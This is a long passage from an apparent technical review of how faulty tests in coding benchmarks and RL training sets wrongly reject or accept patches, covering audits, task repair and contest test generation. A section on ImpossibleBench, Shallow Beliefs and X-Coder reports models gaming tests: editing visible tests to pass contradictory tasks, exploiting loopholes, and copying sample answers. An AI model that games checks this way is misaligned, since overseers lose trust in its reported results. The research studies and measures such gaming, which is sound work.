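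An experiment on false positives suggests that test errors tied to single tasks may change a model less than one rule that applies everywhere. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python problems, once with their original tests and once with a much larger set of extra tests. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, but the share of rewarded programs that were wrong started at its long-run level and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs. On held-out problems, the two trained versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it to look for weak tests. The experiment covers small models and short programs, and it is only indirect evidence about wrong rejections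 because it studied wrong acceptances.

The best evidence on wrong rejections in code comes from individual tasks in Zhang and colleagues' runs. In pandas-53409, the deprecation task, the hidden test requires two sentences of warning text, 27 words in total, and the update examined earlier favoured the samples that reproduced them.

That shows which way training pushed the model, but not that the model moved that way. Before training, two of eight samples passed (25%). In six groups from two training runs, eight of 48 passed (17%). These samples are too few to make the drop meaningful, and the 48 combine early and late groups. Still, the results show no sign that the model was converging on the project's wording.

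The hidden tests for moto-5137 also require paging for a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Only one of 40 training samples passed, and it did so by changing that function too. The Dr. GRPO loss gave this sample an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven in its group −0.125 each, so the update favoured the larger change because of a single success.

### Which flawed tasks train the model

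The successful Moto sample was unusual because the model almost never passed the flawed tasks that it had failed every time before training. Zhang and colleagues report that its average reward on those tasks stayed at 0.8% during training. Models trained on the audited set averaged 7.6% on the tasks that the audit had kept but that had also never been solved before training. Because the verifier rejected nearly every attempt at the flawed tasks, they supplied only 0.9% of the gradient-carrying groups.

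The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the gradient-carrying groups, but not all of these groups were misleading. When Zhang and colleagues re-graded 20 of these tasks without the suspicious assertions, 153 of 515 unrewarded patches passed. Of the 49 gradient-carrying groups, 26 contained at least one of these patches.

If those 20 tasks are typical, roughly one in ten of all gradient-carrying groups included a penalized patch that would have passed without the suspicious assertions. Using only the verdicts that both auditing models upheld lowers the estimate to about one in 15. Both estimates are rough, because the 20 tasks are the ones where the assertions could be switched off cleanly, and some of the newly passing patches may still be wrong.

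The suspicious assertions also left some groups without a gradient on tasks the model sometimes solved. Of the 36 groups on these 20 tasks in which every reward was zero, 16 contained a patch that passed once the assertions were turned off. The same assertion can therefore remove the gradient when no sample in a group includes the detail it requires, and misdirect the gradient when some sample does.

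Across all 142 flawed tasks, 706 of 3,613 unrewarded patches passed once suspicious assertions were switched off. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't automatically switch off 104 of the 221 suspicious assertions.

### Why filters keep the harmful tasks

Developers already filter training data by how often the model succeeds. Some drop tasks the model never solves, while DAPO discards groups of attempts with equal rewards, which produce no gradient. Neither method checks why a patch failed. DAPO keeps every group with unequal rewards, whether they differ because some patches are wrong or because some lack a detail the task didn't state.

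Dropping never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks from the original set, but only 21 of the 482 gradient-carrying groups on flawed tasks, or about 4%. Zhang and colleagues tested this filter by training on a version of the set that replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with additional sometimes-solved ones.

| | Original tasks | Never-solved tasks replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks, out of 512 | 142 | 97 |
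| Groups in which every reward is zero | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| Groups that carry a gradient | 61.6% | 70.8% |
| Share of gradient-carrying groups on sometimes-solved flawed tasks | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The filter saved compute, as intended, but the share of the training signal that came from flawed tasks hardly changed. Because more groups now carried a gradient, the number of flawed-task groups that did so rose from 482 to about 540, over three runs with 3,840 groups in total.

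A developer could set a stricter threshold that also drops tasks the model solves only once or twice in eight attempts. This would remove more flawed tasks, because flaws are more common among tasks with lower pass rates. But it would also remove sound tasks that are hard for the model, which are valuable for training. The pass rate can't separate the two groups, because a sample fails whether it misses an unstated detail or gets the logic wrong.

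### Guessing, remembering and doing more

A test that requires an unstated detail rewards any method of producing that detail. With public software, a model can reproduce original code it has memorized. In 2024, OpenAI judged it nearly impossible for an agent to pass the scikit-learn test that requires an exact deprecation message. By 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible, including the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter.

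OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns about each task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task statement for at least some tasks. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems that were in their training data, because they have extra information that helps them pass underspecified tests.

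These findings come from evaluating finished models. They show that a model can pass an over-specified test from memory, but the claim that rewarding such passes makes a model rely more on memory is an inference. In pandas-53409, the matching text is long enough that the successful samples plausibly came from memory. A model could also have produced the text by imitating how the project phrases other warnings, and the pass counts can't show which happened.

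A habit of doing more than the issue asks could more plausibly spread from task to task than a memorized pandas sentence, which helps with only one test. About half of the flawed tasks in SWE-Gym involve behaviour beyond the issue, and on many of them a model might gain by extending its change to related functions. But every additional edit could also break something and fail the tests for existing behaviour. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether patches grew broader during training, so the Moto group shows only that the reward can favour such a habit.

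There is also some evidence that training didn't teach the model a general skill of anticipating unstated requirements. With that skill, it should have started to pass more of the flawed tasks it had never solved, but its reward on them stayed at 0.8%. This evidence is weak, because those tasks probably require the details that are hardest to guess and the run lasted only 80 steps. It does suggest that a 9-billion-parameter model doesn't learn the skill quickly.

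### Tests that contradict the statement

Some tests even require something that the problem statement rules out. In one benchmark task, OpenAI found that the example output in the prompt begins with one space, while the hidden test requires two. Training on this task would penalize a model for following the prompt exactly, and the model could pass only by departing from the example.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately created such contradictions to measure how often models cheat. They altered tests from existing benchmarks so that no program could pass without violating the statement, and told the models to follow the statement when the two conflicted. GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, still passed 54% of the repository tasks in one version of the benchmark. The models could read and edit the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, the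 pass rate fell almost to zero.

They also gave models the option of reporting a faulty task and stopping. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Ordinary RLVR doesn't offer this option, or at least doesn't reward using it, so a model that correctly reports an impossible test gets the same 0 as one that writes nonsense.

*ImpossibleBench* measures finished models, so it can't show what training on contradictory tests would teach them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) does train on such tests, with the aim of producing models that cheat. Its training environment contains 103 contest problems with deliberately incorrect tests and known loopholes that make those tests easy to get around. Developers of ordinary training sets try to prevent this combination. Over-specified hidden tests alone usually offer no such loopholes, because a model can't edit tests or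 copy expected answers that it has no access to.

In *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 attempts at contest problems by a model they had trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty attempts contained a shortcut, usually sample answers copied into the program. Fifty-nine of these failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. The shortcuts therefore rarely helped against hidden tests, but because the count covers only the trained model, it doesn't show whether training made them more or less common.

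### Hidden tests can also encourage thorough work

A hidden test can teach a useful habit if the task statement contains what the test requires. The model can't see the test, so it has to work out what a correct program should do, and checking more cases improves its chances. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report signs of this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks graded by hidden checks. The reward was the fraction of checks for new requirements that passed, or zero if the patch broke existing behaviour.

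They then compared how the model worked before and after training. One task required a programming language to support default parameter values in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model implemented and tested only the anonymous form, and failed. After training, it began with the named example from the task statement, then tried anonymous functions, multi-line parameter lists and other variants. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the hidden checks encouraged this, because a model's own tests of the requirements are its best evidence about the reward.

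The evidence for this explanation is limited. The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks, but Mehta and colleagues trained only one model, once, and did not train another with visible tests for comparison. They chose their examples from tasks that the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, so these examples were likely to show improved habits. They also work for Surge AI, which built the tasks.

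The tasks also differ from SWE-Gym's in that their statements list the edge cases, exact interfaces and output formats that the hidden checks cover. In another example, a statement with 20 requirements required two methods on a particular object. The untrained model wrote them as separate functions and failed 16 of 137 tests. The rejection was fair because the statement specified where the methods belonged. If it had described only what they should do, the same 16 failures would have been false negatives, and testing against the statement would not have prevented them.

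The results are therefore compatible with the harm from over-specified tests. When the task statement is complete, a model that checks more cases finds more of its own mistakes. When the statement omits requirements, checking more cases can't reveal the wording of a pandas warning, but it might lead a model to the second Moto function. The same habit would then count as thoroughness if the statement were complete and as unrequested work if it weren't. An experiment could separate the effects by training on the same tasks and hidden checks twice, once with some requirements deleted from the statements.

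## Repairing or removing flawed repository tasks, and the effect on training

Developers whose training sets contain over-specified tests face the reverse of that experiment, because the task statements already omit requirements that the tests check. For each task, they can add the missing requirements to the statement, relax the test, or drop the task.

In the pandas task, the first option adds the exact deprecation warning to the problem statement. A patch with a different warning still fails, but the failure is now fair because the statement specifies the wording. The second option changes the test to accept any clear deprecation warning, so the same patch passes. The third option removes the task, which eliminates the wrong rejection but also anything useful the model could have learned from the task.

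The simplest option is to drop flawed tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter in which a model judges each mined task three times on every quality criterion, and a single valid negative judgment rejects the task. Such a strict rule also discards sound tasks. If each judgment wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, independently of the others, one criterion alone would discard 14% of the sound tasks. Dropping flawed tasks also makes a training set easier, because flawed tests are most common among the tasks that a model never solves.

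*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives a model instructions for relaxing tests. The model should change as little as possible, loosen only what the specification leaves open and add no requirements, and the new tests must still reject the unfixed code. If no edit meets these conditions, the model marks the task as unrelaxable. Every fix that passed the old tests must pass the new ones, so relaxing can lower ρ_FN but not raise it, and can raise ρ_FP but not lower it. Requiring the tests to reject the unfixed code is a weak safeguard against false positives, because they could still accept a partial fix.

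Human engineers can choose between these options case by case, but this takes time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes each. The project repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89, and checked each repair by blind re-implementation. At that rate, SWE-Gym's 2,265 usable tasks would take about 1,250 hours, so builders of training sets leave most of this work to models.

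### Adding the missing requirement

Zhang and colleagues prefer to repair a flawed task by changing its statement. They ruled this out for 471 of SWE-Gym's flawed tasks, mostly because both auditing models judged that no change to the statement would help. In nearly all the rest of these 471 tasks, the test needed a private name or an internal module, or checked the calls made to a mock. They also removed flawed tasks that the model always solves, which they would not have trained on anyway. That left 588 tasks to repair.

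Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the tasks by adding a few requirements to each task statement so that every suspicious test assertion followed from the text. It was not allowed to give file paths, private names or the solution. The fail-to-pass tests stayed the same, except in one task where the researchers relaxed the test instead.

Each repair then had to pass four checks:

1. A program looked for file paths and private names, and confirmed that any quotations were exact.
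2. Both auditing models confirmed that each new requirement matched a suspicious assertion, which kept out unrelated hints.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for leaks of the solution, and an objection from either was enough to reject the repair. GPT-5.6 Sol got this job because it had caught more leaks than GPT-6.1 Sol in a pilot.
4. If two or more samples from the model in training still failed the same assertion in the same way, the auditing models debated whether the test was still at fault.

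Finally, each repaired task went through the whole audit again. Only 184 of the 588 tasks (31%) passed every step. Another 341 failed either one of the four checks or a trial in which Claude attempted the repaired task without seeing the tests, 32 failed the second audit, and for 31 Claude could not write a repair. Roughly one in six flawed tasks ended up repaired, and the others were lost.

A flawed task may need only one more sentence, as getmoto/moto-4846 did. The issue reports that removing a permission that doesn't exist raises no error in Moto, whereas the real Amazon service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The hidden test also requires the error message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue doesn't mention. The auditing models' two alternative patches raised the right error with a different message, and both failed. After the repair added a sentence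 stating the message, the model in training solved the task in seven of eight samples, up from none. The added sentence contains almost no information about how to fix the bug, so the wording of the message had probably been the main obstacle.

In iterative/dvc-4005, passes also rose from none to seven of eight, but the cause is less clear. The issue is about metrics and plots, while the hidden test directly calls a method named `DvcTree.open`. The repair had to name this method, which also tells the model where the fix belongs, so some of the improvement may come from that hint. Similarly, the average rise of 2.1 passes out of eight on repaired tasks shows that the missing information mattered, but some of that information may also have made the programming easier.

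Liu and colleagues rewrote 1,233 issues for *Arctic-SWE* under similar rules. Their judge could edit only the issue text. It had to keep the original's voice and its example for reproducing the bug, and describe the expected behavior rather than how to implement it. It could not name private helpers or file locations that the reference fix introduces.

One of these issues comes from cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The issue describes cookiecutter deleting existing files when a hook (a script that runs during generation) fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests require it to keep those files after a different failure, caused by an undefined variable in the template. The judge wrote a patch that fixed only the hook case, so it passed one of the three tests and earned no reward. The rewritten issue asks cookiecutter to keep existing files whenever generation stops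 partway.

Of the 1,235 attempted rewrites, Liu and colleagues rejected only two, both for leaving out parts of the original text. No second model reviewed the rewrites for leaks. The stricter checks on SWE-Gym probably explain much of the contrast with its 31%, since both projects had already set aside tasks they considered beyond repair. Some of the 1,233 rewrites may contain hints that those checks would have caught.

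Adding a missing requirement to the issue statement doesn't always produce a task worth training on. In walinuxagent-951, the issue could say that `usage()` must return its text instead of printing it. Liu and colleagues reject such tasks because the addition would turn a request to fix a bug into one to reproduce a particular implementation. Their judge therefore checks the tests before the issue. In the opposite order, it would keep unreasonable tests and add their requirements to the issue. The dvc-4005 repair is a borderline case, since it also prescribes an interface.

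### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the audit leads to a better model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set:

- The original set is the sample of SWE-Gym tasks examined in earlier sections.
- The filtered set is the version of that sample without never-solved tasks.
- The audited set contains tasks that passed the audit or were repaired. It has as many never-solved tasks as the original set and nearly the same average pass rate before training (49.8%, compared with 48.3%).
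- The fourth set has the same tasks as the audited set, plus extra tests against wrong patches.

The original set is a filtered version of SWE-Gym. Besides the screening described earlier, the researchers had removed statements that a model rated as underspecified and limited the share of never-solved tasks. The comparison therefore measures what the audit adds to ordinary cleaning.

They evaluated the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the cleaned version of SWE-bench Pro, none of which came from a repository used in training. They used another 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the task, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

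| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | +1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | +0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | +4.5 ± 2.2 |

Training on the audited set produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original set. The best original run outscored the worst audited run on each benchmark, but all three audited runs had a higher average gain across the two benchmarks (2.8 to 5.1 points) than any original run (0.4 to 2.3 points). If the audit made no difference, the three audited runs would take the top three places one time in 20. The gain is probably real, but three runs per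 set are too few to measure its size precisely.

The result for the pass-rate filter is less certain because it depends on a single run that finished 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain rises from 0.9 to 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. The audited set still leads the filtered one by at least 1.6 points on average, whichever single run is left out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that auditing works better than filtering than that filtering does not help.

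On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, runs trained on the original and audited sets scored about the same for the first 40 of 80 steps, then diverged. The average score for the original set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, not far above the 46.8% before training. The audited set ended at 53.0% and the filtered set at 49.3%. At the last step, every audited run scored higher than every original run.

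The best checkpoints came at steps 20 to 30 for models trained on the original set, and at steps 60 to 70 for those trained on the audited set. At 16 tasks per step, one pass through 512 tasks takes 32 steps, so the models trained on the original set peaked before they had seen every task and declined as tasks repeated. That timing would fit a model that gradually learns the quirks of faulty tests, but the experiment doesn't show what caused the decline, and 100 tasks give a noisy measure of it.

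The table compares peak scores, which came early in training for the original set and later for the audited set. A developer who trained for all 80 steps and kept the final model would have seen a gap of five points on the 100 tasks, about twice as large as in the table.

### Where the gain may come from

More frequent learning signals can't explain the gain. The filtered set had a larger share of gradient-carrying groups than the audited set (65.9%), but the filtered models did no better than the original ones on average. Training reward didn't predict performance either, since it was highest on the filtered set, at 60.6%, compared with 57.8% on the audited set and 52.1% on the original.

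Zhang and colleagues see two possible causes in the audit itself. The audit removes or repairs flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, which a pass-rate filter keeps. The audited set also contains hard tasks that the model can learn from. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups in the audited set, compared with 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered set. The runs can't separate the two causes.

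Repaired statements probably account for little of the gain, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had one. The comparison mainly tests the effect of removing and replacing flawed tasks. Nobody has compared repair with removal directly, for instance by training on the same tasks with and without the added requirement.

The replacements differ from the tasks they replaced in other ways. The two sets share 314 tasks, and each has 198 of its own. The audit removed 156 of the 198 tasks found only in the original set, and most of the other 42 were left out because their audits had not finished in time. Most of the new tasks came from further down the same random ranking, but 53 came from outside the original pool. The audited set has a longer median statement (2,353 characters, compared with 2,040) and a median of one fail-to-pass test instead of two. Longer statements and fewer tests may make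 tasks easier to learn from, even at the same pass rate.

The benchmarks have faulty tests too. Zhang and colleagues assume that these errors affect the results for all the training sets alike, but they might not. If training on over-specified tests had taught a model to match unstated details, the model would pass more of the faulty benchmark tests, and the benefit of the audit would look smaller than it is. The gain was about the same size on SWE-bench Pro, where engineers had repaired more than half of the tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

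### Results from other projects

*The Verification Horizon* also reports a gain from removing flawed tasks. The Qwen Team used its agentic judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or badly matched tests, then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without this filter. The model trained on filtered data did better on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified. The paper shows these results only as training curves, without scores in the text.

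This experiment uses a different model and collection, but it provides less evidence about false negatives because the judge's labels also cover other defects. Many of the tasks the judge marks as low-quality were never solved, so the filter probably also made the training set easier.

Liu and colleagues tested their selection by training Qwen3.5-4B separately on 7,500 curated tasks and on a control set of the same size. The control set contained the same number of tasks from each of the three source collections and consisted mostly of tasks that their judge had rejected. The model trained on curated tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five steps where they compared the two. By step 250, it had solved 35.3% of its training tasks in all eight samples of a group, compared with 23.8% for the control model.

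Two features of the control set make this result hard to apply to false negatives. First, the comparison is between accepted and rejected tasks, whereas a developer would normally choose between curated tasks and an unsorted mixture, so it probably overstates the benefit of curation. (R2E-Gym is a partial exception because it had too few rejected tasks, so about a third of its share of the control set came from accepted tasks with their original issues.) Second, most rejected tasks had a defect other than overly restrictive tests. If the control tasks were drawn at random from the rejected ones, about half had tests that were too loose, and only about a quarter had tests that were too restrictive. The gain could therefore come mainly from removing false positives.

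The comparison also rests on single runs. Another pair of runs from the same project had less favourable results. A 4B model trained on 3,606 unaltered R2E-Gym tasks scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on the 7,500 curated tasks scored 65.0%. But both scored 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro, and on the cleaned version the curated model scored slightly lower, 59.7% to 60.5%. The two runs differed in several settings as well as in their data, and the researchers chose checkpoints by their SWE-bench Verified scores, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of curation. It does show that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

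### When stronger tests reject correct patches

Many developers also want to strengthen tests that accept wrong patches, but each new test may reject correct patches too.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks that their judge had flagged as too loose. One of these tasks is to add support for whole directories to doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation. A patch that processed only files ending in .md or .rst earned full reward, although users can configure other extensions. One new test requires doccmd to process a custom extension and skip .rst files when the user has excluded them.

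The model that wrote the tests could require only what follows from the issue or the project's established public behaviour. Its instructions ruled out checks on private helpers, call counts, implementation constants, and wording specific to the reference fix. Before accepting the new tests, a program confirmed that the reference fix still passed and the original code still failed.

This is the same check that lets over-specified tests into training sets. Liu and colleagues later added a check in which a deliberately wrong patch must pass the old tests and fail the new ones, but they had run it on only 20 tasks. It shows that a new test catches a real mistake, but it can't show whether the test rejects correct patches either.

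Liu and colleagues trained one model with the old tests and one with the new, stronger tests on the same 4,889 tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the results. The model trained with the new tests still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every step they compared. It reached 59.1% at step 200, while the other model never got above 55.5% in the first 350 steps. Any new wrong rejections apparently did less harm than the old wrong acceptances, though this too rests on one run per set of tests.

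Zhang and colleagues used stricter controls for their fourth training set. They started with passing patches that both auditing models had labelled wrong and that broke existing behaviour in a way a script could demonstrate. The script became a new test if it passed on the original code, on the reference fix, and on every other patch that had passed the old tests and did not count as a false positive. At least one such patch besides the reference fix had to exist, so that each test was run on more than one solution before it could affect a reward.

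They then took half of the passing patches from training on the audited set and deleted any new test that rejected one of these patches, unless both models considered the patch wrong. This left 493 tests on 143 tasks. On these tasks, the remaining tests rejected 18.9% of the passing patches in the other half, which had not been used to build the tests. Both models judged 96.1% of the rejected patches to be wrong. If those judgments are right, the tests wrongly rejected at most 0.7% of these held-out patches.

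The human check suggests a higher figure. The two annotators who had checked the audit's false negatives also examined 15 patches that it had counted as false positives. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. If the same share of all newly rejected patches were correct, a fifth to a third, the new tests would wrongly reject about 4% to 6% of the patches that had passed before. Fifteen patches are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the controls are reliable only if their labels are accurate.

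The controls also limit how many false positives the new tests can catch. Another 81 tasks had known false positives but received no new tests, usually because the reference fix was the only passing patch that could be used to validate a test. In pydantic-8650, a task from a Python data-validation library, five of the seven distinct passing patches were false positives. The researchers built five tests but discarded four because each rejected a patch on which the models disagreed. The remaining test catches one of the five false positives. Overall, the new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches from training.

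Training with these tests made no detectable difference to benchmark scores and barely changed the model's patches. On the tasks with new tests, the average reward was about 13 points lower than in the audited runs without them. Re-grading those runs' patches with the new tests lowered their reward by about the same amount, so the model had learned very little from the stricter rewards about avoiding the mistakes.

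The contrast with *Arctic-SWE* may be due to the share of tasks that received stronger tests. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in the comparison and trained for hundreds of steps, while Zhang and colleagues added new tests to 28% of the tasks and trained for 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks may also have hidden an improvement, because their original tests accept some wrong patches too.

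## Building contest test suites that accept correct programs

Repository tasks often come with only one known-correct patch, the reference fix, for checking a new test. Contest problems usually have many known-correct programs, because many people submit programs to sites such as Codeforces and the site's judge accepts or rejects each one. A developer can run these programs on a new test suite and measure the fraction of accepted programs that fail, which gives ρ_FN, and the fraction of rejected programs that pass, which gives ρ_FP. Papers often report 1 − ρ_FN, called recall or the true-positive rate.

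Developers need new test suites because contest sites keep most of their tests private. CodeContests, a widely used collection of 13,610 problems, created more tests by mutating the few test inputs it had. *CodeContests+* evaluated these tests on 10,166 of the problems, using 1.72 million labelled submissions. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. *CodeContests+* attributes this to invalid inputs and the lack of special judges for problems with several right answers.

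### From an input to a verdict

The newer suites start with an input generator, which is a program written by a language model to produce test inputs. The model can write out a short list of numbers itself, but not a graph with a million vertices. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of input for each problem. The model writes some small inputs directly, and it designs generators for others that should break specific wrong programs. The rest are random, either drawn from the whole allowed range or, for problems with a few types of answer (such as "Yes" and "No"), generated separately for each type.

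Generators mainly catch wrong programs. In an example from He and colleagues, a program must find the longest walk to the right along a row of squares without stepping up. A slow program restarts its search from every square. On random heights each walk is short, so the program finishes quickly, but on 100,000 steadily falling heights it needs about five billion steps and times out. Large inputs like this one also bring correct programs closer to the time limit, and generated inputs can break the rules of the problem. The remaining steps therefore have to guard against false negatives.

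A validator is a second program that checks each input against the constraints in the problem statement. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues show a validator for a problem about collecting candies from a row of boxes. It checks, among other things, that there are between 1 and 50 boxes, that the starting box exists and that every box has a valid colour. Discarding inputs that fail these checks prevents tests from rejecting correct programs that rely on the constraints. Some constraints take more work to check. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do a list of tasks and guarantee that no tasks depend on each other in a circle. If a generator adds a circle, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. When *CodeContests+* ran its validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the old collection, only 67.1% passed.

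A validator can be wrong too. The researchers run it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which exposes validators that reject valid data. They have no automatic way to notice that a validator has overlooked a constraint, so a few invalid inputs remain. (Human problem setters make the same mistake: one problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an invalid test.)

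Next, each input needs an expected output. He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions and require two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Chambon and colleagues run up to ten and require at least two to print identical outputs on all 15 inputs from a generator. Both rules make it less likely that a bug in one reference program determines the expected output, but neither catches a bug that two programs share. Two programs may also agree because they search in the same order, so their agreement doesn't show that their answer is the only correct one.

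Problems with several valid answers need an output checker, or special judge. *CodeContests+* reports that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers, and 25.4% of the problems in He and colleagues' collection needed a special judging function. For problems with one valid answer, *CodeContests+* has the model choose from a list of ready-made checkers, which remove false negatives caused by formatting. Some allow a numerical error of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, one ignores spacing, and one accepts both "YES" and "yes".

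The model has to write its own checker for the other problems. *CodeContests+* tests these checkers by giving them the sample output from the problem statement as if a program had printed it. This catches a checker that rejects the sample but misses one that accepts only the stored answer. The admission check for repository tasks has the same weakness. Running the checker on the outputs of several accepted programs would be a better test, because these programs often find different valid answers. Chambon and colleagues avoid custom checkers and instead try to remove ambiguous problems, which is safer but loses data.

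Finally, the time limit has to suit the inputs, the programming language and the machine. If many known-correct programs time out on a new input, the input is too large for the limit, even if the problem statement allows it. Chambon and colleagues delete a correctness test when more than 20% of the known-correct programs time out on it. A busy machine can also cause timeouts, so *CodeContests+* runs one program at a time on each pair of reserved processor cores.

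### How many correct programs the new suites accept

He and colleagues compared their test suite, HardTests, with the tests from CodeContests and from TACO, another training collection, whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. For each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, three language models wrote ten programs each. To get trustworthy verdicts, the researchers submitted the Codeforces programs to that site and ran the others on AtCoder's official tests. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct.

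| Programs written by | ρ_FN: TACO | ρ_FN: CodeContests | ρ_FN: HardTests | Precision: TACO | Precision: CodeContests | Precision: HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 21.1% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 70.2% | 61.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Humans | 19.2% | 13.7% | 7.0% | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

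HardTests wrongly rejects fewer programs than either older suite in every row. It also has the highest precision on the models' programs, though not on the human ones. Precision differs from 1 − ρ_FP because it also depends on what fraction of the programs are correct. A weak model writes many wrong programs, so even a small ρ_FP lets through enough of them to lower precision a lot.

When He and colleagues used only the small inputs that the model wrote directly, ρ_FN was 0.6 to 1.9 points lower than with the full suite, but precision was also 12 to 37 points lower.

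For CodeContests, the ρ_FN of 10% to 14% in the table is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. If the tests for 4,000 of 10,166 problems reject at least 90% of correct programs, the average ρ_FN across all problems must be at least 35%. The two studies used different problems, and He and colleagues had to rebuild the CodeContests tests for AtCoder. They may also have compared outputs more leniently, which would greatly reduce false rejections if missing checkers cause many of them. Both studies found that the older tests reject far too many correct programs, but neither figure should be used as the rate for CodeContests in general.

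*CodeContests+* reports the number of problems on which ρ_FN and ρ_FP are both at most 10%, but not average error rates for its own suite. With an average of 25 tests per problem, the new suite has over 80% more such problems than the old one, which had about 100 tests per problem. With 98 tests, it has almost twice as many. The gain from 25 to 98 tests presumably comes from catching more wrong programs, because extra tests cannot lower ρ_FN.

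### When a new test rejects a known-correct program

When a new test rejects a known-correct program, either the test or the program's label may be wrong. Chambon and colleagues, who also started from CodeContests, had to decide how many such rejections to tolerate. They first discarded solutions that failed the original tests, so nearly all the remaining known-correct programs passed those tests. On 257 problems from a random sample, their new correctness tests reduced the average ρ_FP from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of known-correct programs that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. If all the labels were right, J would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.88, so the extra tests would have made the suites slightly worse.

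The losses were very uneven. The pass rate of known-correct programs stayed the same on 121 of the 257 problems, but fell by more than 25 points on 34 and by more than 50 on 20. The researchers inspected individual cases by hand, and the same symptom turned out to have different causes:

| Problem | Known-correct programs that fail | ρ_FP before and after | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/67 | 88% | 5.3% → 0% | Inputs too large, so correct programs time out |
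| train/97 | 52% | 27.6% → 0% | An input violates the problem's constraints |
| train/86 | 52% | 6.7% → 0.1% | Subtler constraint violations |
| train/20 | 7% | 0% → 0% | Valid tests expose real bugs in the "correct" programs |

In train/20, the original tests had missed the bugs, so the programs kept their "correct" labels. Deleting every test that a program labeled correct fails would have removed the valid tests and continued to reward the bugs. But accepting every new test would have made train/67 nearly impossible to solve.

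Chambon and colleagues therefore set thresholds for deleting tests and dropping problems. They delete new tests that cause too many timeouts, as well as any new test on which more than 40% of the known-correct programs crash or give a different answer. They delete at most 25% of a problem's new tests for timeouts and at most 30% of the rest for other failures, so that a problem cannot qualify by losing most of its tests. They then drop the problem if more than 25% of its known-correct programs still fail, if fewer than five remain, or if more than 5% of the known-wrong programs pass.

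The 25% limit allows some hard problems to be kept. On train/77, about 19% of the 154 known-correct programs fail the new tests, but ρ_FP falls from 20.3% to 3.0%. The researchers kept this problem because manual inspection suggested it was difficult, with many subtleties that the original tests hadn't covered. They dropped train/88, where nine of the 11 known-correct programs failed even after the worst tests had been removed. In the full collection, this stage removed 867 of 3,928 problems.

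A budget based on counts can miss an invalid input if few known-correct programs fail on it. Suppose an input breaks the constraints in a way that affects only programs using binary search, which make up 7% of the known-correct ones. Judged by failure counts alone, this case is indistinguishable from train/20. A validator could tell them apart because it examines the input and ignores how many programs fail.

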